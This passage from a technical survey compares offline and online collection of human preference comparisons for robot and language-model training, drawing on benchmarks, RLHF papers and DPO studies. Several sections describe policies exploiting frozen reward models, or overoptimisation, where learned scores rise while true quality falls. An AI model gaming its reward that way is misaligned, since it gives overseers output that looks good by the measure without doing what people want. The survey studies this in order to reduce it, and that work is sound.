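| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

With the new model, training on fixed human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward in the walking and arm tasks. The usual model did much worse in the mazes, perhaps because it is harder to tell from a short clip which steps helped the robot reach a distant goal. On Hopper and Walker, most of the improvement comes from one of the four datasets, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5.

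Later methods are designed to learn more from each human answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare each step of a clip with the most similar step in expert demonstrations and give more weight to close matches. They report better results on robot-arm tasks than earlier methods that combine demonstrations with preference comparisons. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reduces the number of preference comparisons needed by first learning a representation from recordings without rewards.

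### Good scores from wrong rewards

High scores on offline benchmarks are weaker evidence for a reward model than they appear. Li and colleagues trained offline algorithms on rewards that were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Across dozens of benchmark datasets, these rewards often still produced good policies, some of which did better than those trained on the true reward.

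Hopper shows how this can happen. The recording stops when the robot falls, so a pessimistic algorithm has no data on what follows and assigns it a low value. It therefore learns behaviour that stays within the recorded states for a long time. In these recordings that means staying upright and hopping, which also earns a high true reward. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. The early endings provide information about the task, much like those that Christiano and colleagues removed from their online experiments.

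This effect helps a team whose recordings show mostly safe, competent behaviour, because the policy can then work well despite errors in the reward. Li and colleagues warn that recordings can also be biased against what the user wants, in which case even training with the correct reward may fail. More varied recordings raise the best performance the algorithm can reach but can also make the result more sensitive to a wrong reward.

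Shin and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the rewards in 17 datasets with zeros or with the average reward. Training on one Hopper dataset gave a return of 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true reward. In the larger maze, however, the return was at most 35 with the uninformative rewards and 135 with the true reward. Only five datasets met their threshold for a serious loss of performance, and these mostly contained random behaviour or attempts at many different goals. Such datasets are better tests of whether a method has learned what people want.

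The Hopper and Walker results of Kim and colleagues therefore call for some caution, because their main comparison does not include a constant reward. The usual reward model scored 11.6 on one Hopper dataset, so a badly learned reward can ruin a policy there. The new model scored 84.5, but part of that score may come from the recordings.

### Choosing questions from fixed recordings

With fixed recordings, a program can still choose which pairs to ask about. OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains several reward models on the answers so far, then uses each one to train a value function, which estimates the total reward to expect. It asks about the pair of trajectories with the largest value of

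$$\big|\,(V_i(A) - V_j(A)) - (V_i(B) - V_j(B))\,\big|$$

where V<sub>i</sub> and V<sub>j</sub> are two of the value functions.

| Pair | First value function: A, B | Second value function: A, B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6 | 4, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 8, 3 | 4, 7 | 8 |

For pair 1, the two value functions assign different values to each trajectory, but both put A higher by 2, so the answer would not favour either function. For pair 2, one function puts A higher by 5 and the other puts B higher by 3, so the answer is informative. Using values instead of rewards helps the program avoid questions whose answers would not change the policy.

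OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor at steps where the value functions disagree most, so uncertain future rewards count for less. For example, a next state with a value of 10 contributes 9.9 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 7 with a factor of 0.7. This is pessimistic only if values are positive, since a smaller factor moves negative values closer to zero.

Yang and colleagues allowed 10 comparisons per task, each between two 50-step segments. On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, OPRIDE's scores average 67.3, although the paper gives the average as 65.3. The method of Shin and colleagues averaged 30.4 and the Preference Transformer 31.4. An earlier method that also chooses questions for what they reveal about good policies averaged 57.0. On six maze tasks, OPRIDE led that method by less, 56.8 to 52.8.

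A test on seven Meta-World tasks compared ways of choosing questions, with the adjustable discount factor in every version. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement between reward models, and 83 with OPRIDE's rule. About two-thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random questions comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping. Disagreement was the best rule in the experiments of Shin and colleagues, but here it did no better than random questions.

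Yang and colleagues also ran the check that benchmark results need, by training on wrong rewards:

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |

OPRIDE scored highest on these four tasks and on three others. On coffee push and sweep, the agent clearly learned something from the comparisons. On push and soccer, the recordings could account for almost the whole score. A zero reward on push also beat all four competing methods, which scored between 1.8 and 30.7. With only 10 comparisons, those methods had apparently learned rewards that were worse than a zero reward, so OPRIDE's large lead over them on push overstates how much it learned from people.

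### Moving from recordings to live training

Mixed designs begin with recordings and then let the agent act. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons from earlier tasks to train an agent on a new one. In most of its experiments, people first gave 100 answers on each of two or three earlier tasks. The program learns a starting reward model. It also learns to describe pairs of clips similarly across tasks, so that, for instance, a direct approach to an object looks better than a roundabout one whatever the object is.

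The agent then trains online with PEBBLE, without anyone comparing its new clips. The program matches each new pair with similar pairs from the earlier tasks and copies their labels. It weights each copied label by the agreement among the matched labels, multiplied by a factor for how familiar the pair looks. If 80% of the matched labels agree and the pair is as hard to reconstruct as an average pair from the earlier tasks, the weight is 0.8 × e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.29.

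Wang and colleagues report that in simulation PrefO2O matched or outperformed agents trained on comparisons derived from the new task's true reward. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method did poorly in the same tests, although it received 100 human comparisons on the new task. It was designed for about 10,000 comparisons from earlier tasks, far more than it had here.

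They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical Kinova arm, with ten trials per task:

| Task | PrefO2O | PEARL, an earlier transfer method |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The lead is large enough to be convincing over both tasks together, but ten trials do not measure either success rate precisely.

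PrefO2O's online stage solves only part of the offline problem. The agent can try actions missing from the recordings, such as the warehouse robot opening the side door. But people give no new judgments during this stage, so they can't reject an exploit that looks good by the standards of the earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer to tasks where people care about something that none of the earlier tasks involved.

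Continuing to ask people for comparisons avoids this limit. PSPL, the algorithm in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), starts with offline comparisons from raters of differing competence and then collects more online. It repeatedly samples a plausible reward and a plausible model of the environment from what it has learned so far. Agnihotri compared PSPL with two methods that learn only from fixed comparisons in two benchmark environments, and concluded that finding the best policy required online fine-tuning.

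This mixed design is a sensible default for a robot with good recordings and a safe place to practise. The recordings provide a competent starting policy, and the team reserves some comparisons for what the agent does next. If only the recordings or only the safe place is available, the choice depends on the conditions below.

| Consideration | Favours offline collection | Favours online collection |
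|---|---|---|
| Cost of mistakes | Trial and error could injure people or damage equipment | A simulator or a protected workspace makes mistakes cheap |
| Existing recordings | They show every part of the desired behaviour, even if in separate trajectories | They are missing, or show only a narrow range of behaviour |
| Goal | Combining or improving recorded behaviour | Behaviour that nobody has recorded, such as a backflip |
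| People's time | They can judge clips in batches, before training | They can answer throughout training |
| Reuse | Several goals share the same recordings | Each goal needs different behaviour |
| Errors in the reward | The policy can stay close to behaviour that people have judged | The policy has to go further, so people must be able to reject what it finds |

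## Online and offline comparisons in language-model training

Online collection should be easier to arrange for language models than for robots, because training one requires no protected workspace and a bad reply during training injures nobody. Even so, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing systems as offline, meaning that developers collect comparisons once, from a fixed model, and fit the reward model to them. This describes published systems, and chatbot companies may do something different internally.

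### From clips to replies

The language-model version of the 2017 procedure replaces the segment with a prompt x and a reply y. The policy is the language model, which writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action. A person reads several replies to the same prompt and picks the best. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for the whole reply. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the difference between two such numbers instead of the difference between two sums.

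Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four replies at a time, so that the effort of reading the prompt produced more information. The predicted probability that a person picks reply b is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

If one reply scores 1 and the other three score 0, a person should pick the higher-scoring reply 48% of the time, compared with 73% when there is only one other reply and it scores 0.

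Language-model training needs no simulator, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. It also doesn't need a reward at each time step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the policy a learned reward only when the summary was finished. With one reward per reply, a constant added to every reply's score cancels out, so replies can differ in length without the problem that clips of unequal length cause. The training algorithm still has to determine which tokens contributed to the score.

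An untrained robot has little to lose, but a language model can already write fluent text before this stage, and training on a flawed reward could ruin that. Both teams therefore held the policy π near its starting model π₀ by training on

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 100 times as likely to write a reply, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. The penalty keeps replies varied and close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. In Ziegler's style tasks, where people judged only the style, the penalty also kept the text coherent.

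Language-model researchers often call training "online" if the policy generates new replies during training, even when a frozen reward model scores them and no new human comparisons are collected. Agnihotri describes this setup as typical. Under the definitions used in robotics, its comparisons are offline and only its experience is new. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves "online" for systems that can collect more comparisons during training.

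### Answers from people, 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and his co-workers directly tested online collection with human labels, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In the offline condition, people compared only the starting model's replies. In the online condition, they also compared the current policy's replies throughout training, and the program refitted the reward model 19 times. As in 2017, most label requests came early. Halfway through training, the program had requested three-quarters of the labels planned after the initial batch.

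People then compared the two finished models:

| Task | Labels | Online model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Online collection made no difference to the style tasks, where 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. It seems to have helped with summaries, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The introduction to the same paper gives 71% for the Reddit task, not 64%. On that task, people also preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Since doubling the labels appeared to make the model worse, differences between single training runs may be about as large as the advantage of online collection.

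Online collection also failed to stop the model from copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labelers' instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate and quick to check. Labelers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers found worrying.

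Ziegler and colleagues blamed part of this on the online setting, which made quality harder to control. By the time they identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The software was also more complicated. A bug in any part stopped everything, and they could often find the fault only by switching to offline training for a while. They recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

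Stiennon's team adopted this plan and published 64,832 comparisons of summaries, almost 12 times the number that Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. They called the procedure offline, but later batches included summaries by the current policy, so they were collecting data online, only slowly. Between batches they had time to instruct labelers and check their work. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

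People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models than Ziegler's team and changed the algorithm, so their results do not show how much the batches contributed.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. They report that this efficiently improved their data and models. A weekly schedule leaves time to check the labelers while still letting people see what the latest policy does.

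### How quality falls when the reward model stays fixed

Between batches, the policy trains on a frozen reward model and may learn to exploit it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how soon this happens, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then trained policies on the smaller models and scored the policies' replies with both the smaller models and the gold model.

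The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data (this β is not the weight of the penalty). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score is 1 at a KL divergence of 1, reaches its peak of about 1.8 at a divergence of 20, and falls to 0.8 at a divergence of 100. At that point, most of the training has made the policy worse.

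Gao and his co-authors also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gold score followed d(α − βd). They chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the harm from further training. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times did not raise it. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner.

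The KL penalty made the policy stop closer to its starting point, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Their reward models stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show how far fresh comparisons would have moved the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given and did not examine how far a policy can safely move with a certain amount of preference data. It treats the number of comparisons and the distance from the starting model as two separate budgets.

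### Training directly on the comparisons

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which made offline training much simpler. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy writes no replies during training. Like contrastive preference learning for robots, it predicts people's answers from the policy's own probabilities:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(L^+ - L^-)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

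Here y⁺ is the reply the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen reply 148 times as likely as it was and the rejected reply 1/148 as likely. The two logarithms are then about 5 and −5, so the predicted probability that the person prefers y⁺ is 0.73. Raising the probability of each token by only about 11% is enough to make a 50-token reply 148 times as likely.

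Under ideal assumptions, DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward lead to the same policy. If that held in practice, there would be little reason to use reinforcement learning, which is more complicated.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

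### Why fresh replies help

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets. A model with 11 billion parameters supplied all the preference labels. The offline policy trained directly on a fixed set of labelled response pairs. The online policy trained on its own new responses, judged by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same labels. Both policies used the same loss.

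For the same KL divergence, the online policy generally wrote better replies, and its best replies beat the offline policy's best on all four datasets. The researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning does not explain the gap. More labels do not explain it either, because the online policy had none. They tested five other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
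|---|---|---|
| Fresh replies cover more ground | Train offline on the online run's replies, in random order | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
| The fixed replies are too poor | Train offline on replies by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are bad at telling which reply is better | Compare accuracy with the quality of replies | Higher accuracy did not go with better replies |
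| The loss contrasts two replies | Train only on the winning reply | The gap mostly remained |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test is the most surprising, because the offline policy was trained on exactly the same replies as the online one, only in a different order. A little shuffling did no harm, but beyond a certain amount the results got much worse. The replies apparently have to be close to what the policy would generate at that stage of training. Consistent with this, offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting model.

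Tang and colleagues also noticed that offline training made the winning replies less likely. The loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the losing replies' probability falls even more. The probability taken from both goes to other replies, which the comparisons may not cover.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can allow a model to produce replies that nobody has judged. Suppose the starting model writes two replies with equal probability and never writes a third. People prefer the first to the second, and DPO makes the first twice as likely as the second. The loss depends only on the ratio between those two, so probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 fit this preference exactly as well as 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The trained model may therefore sometimes write the third reply, even if it is nonsense.

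Training that samples from the policy would soon produce the third reply, and the KL penalty on it would be infinite because the starting model never writes it. A real language model gives every reply some small probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. Song's team prove that DPO can fail unless the starting model covers every reply that any policy might give. With reinforcement learning that uses a KL penalty, the starting model only has to cover the replies of policies near it, as long as the learned scores are bounded.

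This result may be compatible with the shuffling test, even though better coverage hardly helped there. The shuffled data covered what the online policy had generated, but the test did not examine what the offline policy was generating instead.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues kept DPO's fixed comparisons and added a KL penalty on replies newly sampled from the policy, which needs no new labels. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the human comparisons published by Stiennon's team. GPT-4 rated the model's summaries above the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO, and the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A chat model gained less. Plain DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, and adding the penalty brought it back to 8.09. Using the policy's own replies therefore accounts for part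 of the online advantage, though the researchers note that on summaries their method still won less often than full reinforcement learning.

### Refreshing the replies now and then

DPO can also train on replies that the policy generates during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines an online version in which, at every training step, the policy writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program applies the DPO loss to the best and the worst. This makes DPO less simple, because it needs a reward model again. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions another variant, in which a language model judges replies as they are generated, in place of an annotator.

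Slightly outdated replies did no harm in Tang's experiment, so generating new ones at every step may be unnecessary. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They varied how many training steps passed before the program copied the latest policy into the model that writes the replies. For comparison, they included GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reply's score with the average for a group of replies. A reward model scored replies to general instructions, while a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, so the mathematics training involved no preferences.

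| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new replies every 100 steps | 58.9 | — | — |
| DPO, new replies every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new replies every 5 steps | — | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
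| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, refreshing every 10 steps closed about 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps was enough. But on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, refreshing every 10 steps closed about 40% of the gap, and closing nearly all of it required refreshing every 5 steps. Refreshing only occasionally lets many computers write replies in parallel without waiting for the latest policy.

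This result supports the iterated training that Stiennon's and Bai's teams used, but only indirectly. Ten training steps take far less time than a week, and the reward model in the experiment never changed. The experiment shows how often training needs fresh replies from the language model, but it provides little evidence about how often people need to give new preference judgments.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often give better results but argues that offline methods remain worth exploring, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. Online training requires more computation, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that it is more likely to make a model's replies all alike. When the policy's replies become less varied, the replies it trains on next do too.

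### How many labels online collection saves

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters in four ways:

- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the replies for comparison, and the policy trains afterwards.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, the program retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, and the new policy writes the next replies.
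- **Online:** the program adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with chosen questions:** the policy writes 16 replies to each prompt, and the program asks about the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most.

All three alternatives did much better than offline training. Training with chosen questions needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline training achieved with 200,000, a reduction of more than tenfold. Earlier work on choosing questions for language models had reported two- to fivefold reductions.

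The tenfold figure combines two changes, since the offline method also collected preferences on random pairs of replies. It depends on a third change as well. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got drastically worse, which the team prevented by adding a small positive number to the signal that determines whether the policy makes a reply more or less likely. The signal is normally the predicted probability that the reply wins, minus one half. With 0.01 added, a reply with a 70% chance of winning gets 0.21 instead of 0.20, and its rival gets −0.19 instead of −0.20.

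Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate two fitted curves to project that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones. This projected thousandfold saving is far less certain than the tenfold result, because a billion is 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons they used.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human answers was used instead of people, both to choose between the replies and to evaluate the finished policies. Its choices exactly followed the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumed, and they were free of the shifting standards and shortcuts seen among Ziegler's labelers. The saving could therefore well be smaller with human labelers.

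People would also have to answer quickly. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in groups of 64 means about 310 updates, each of which can run only after people answer its comparisons. In 2019, Ziegler's team kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that labelers always had work, and still found it difficult to maintain the quality of the answers.
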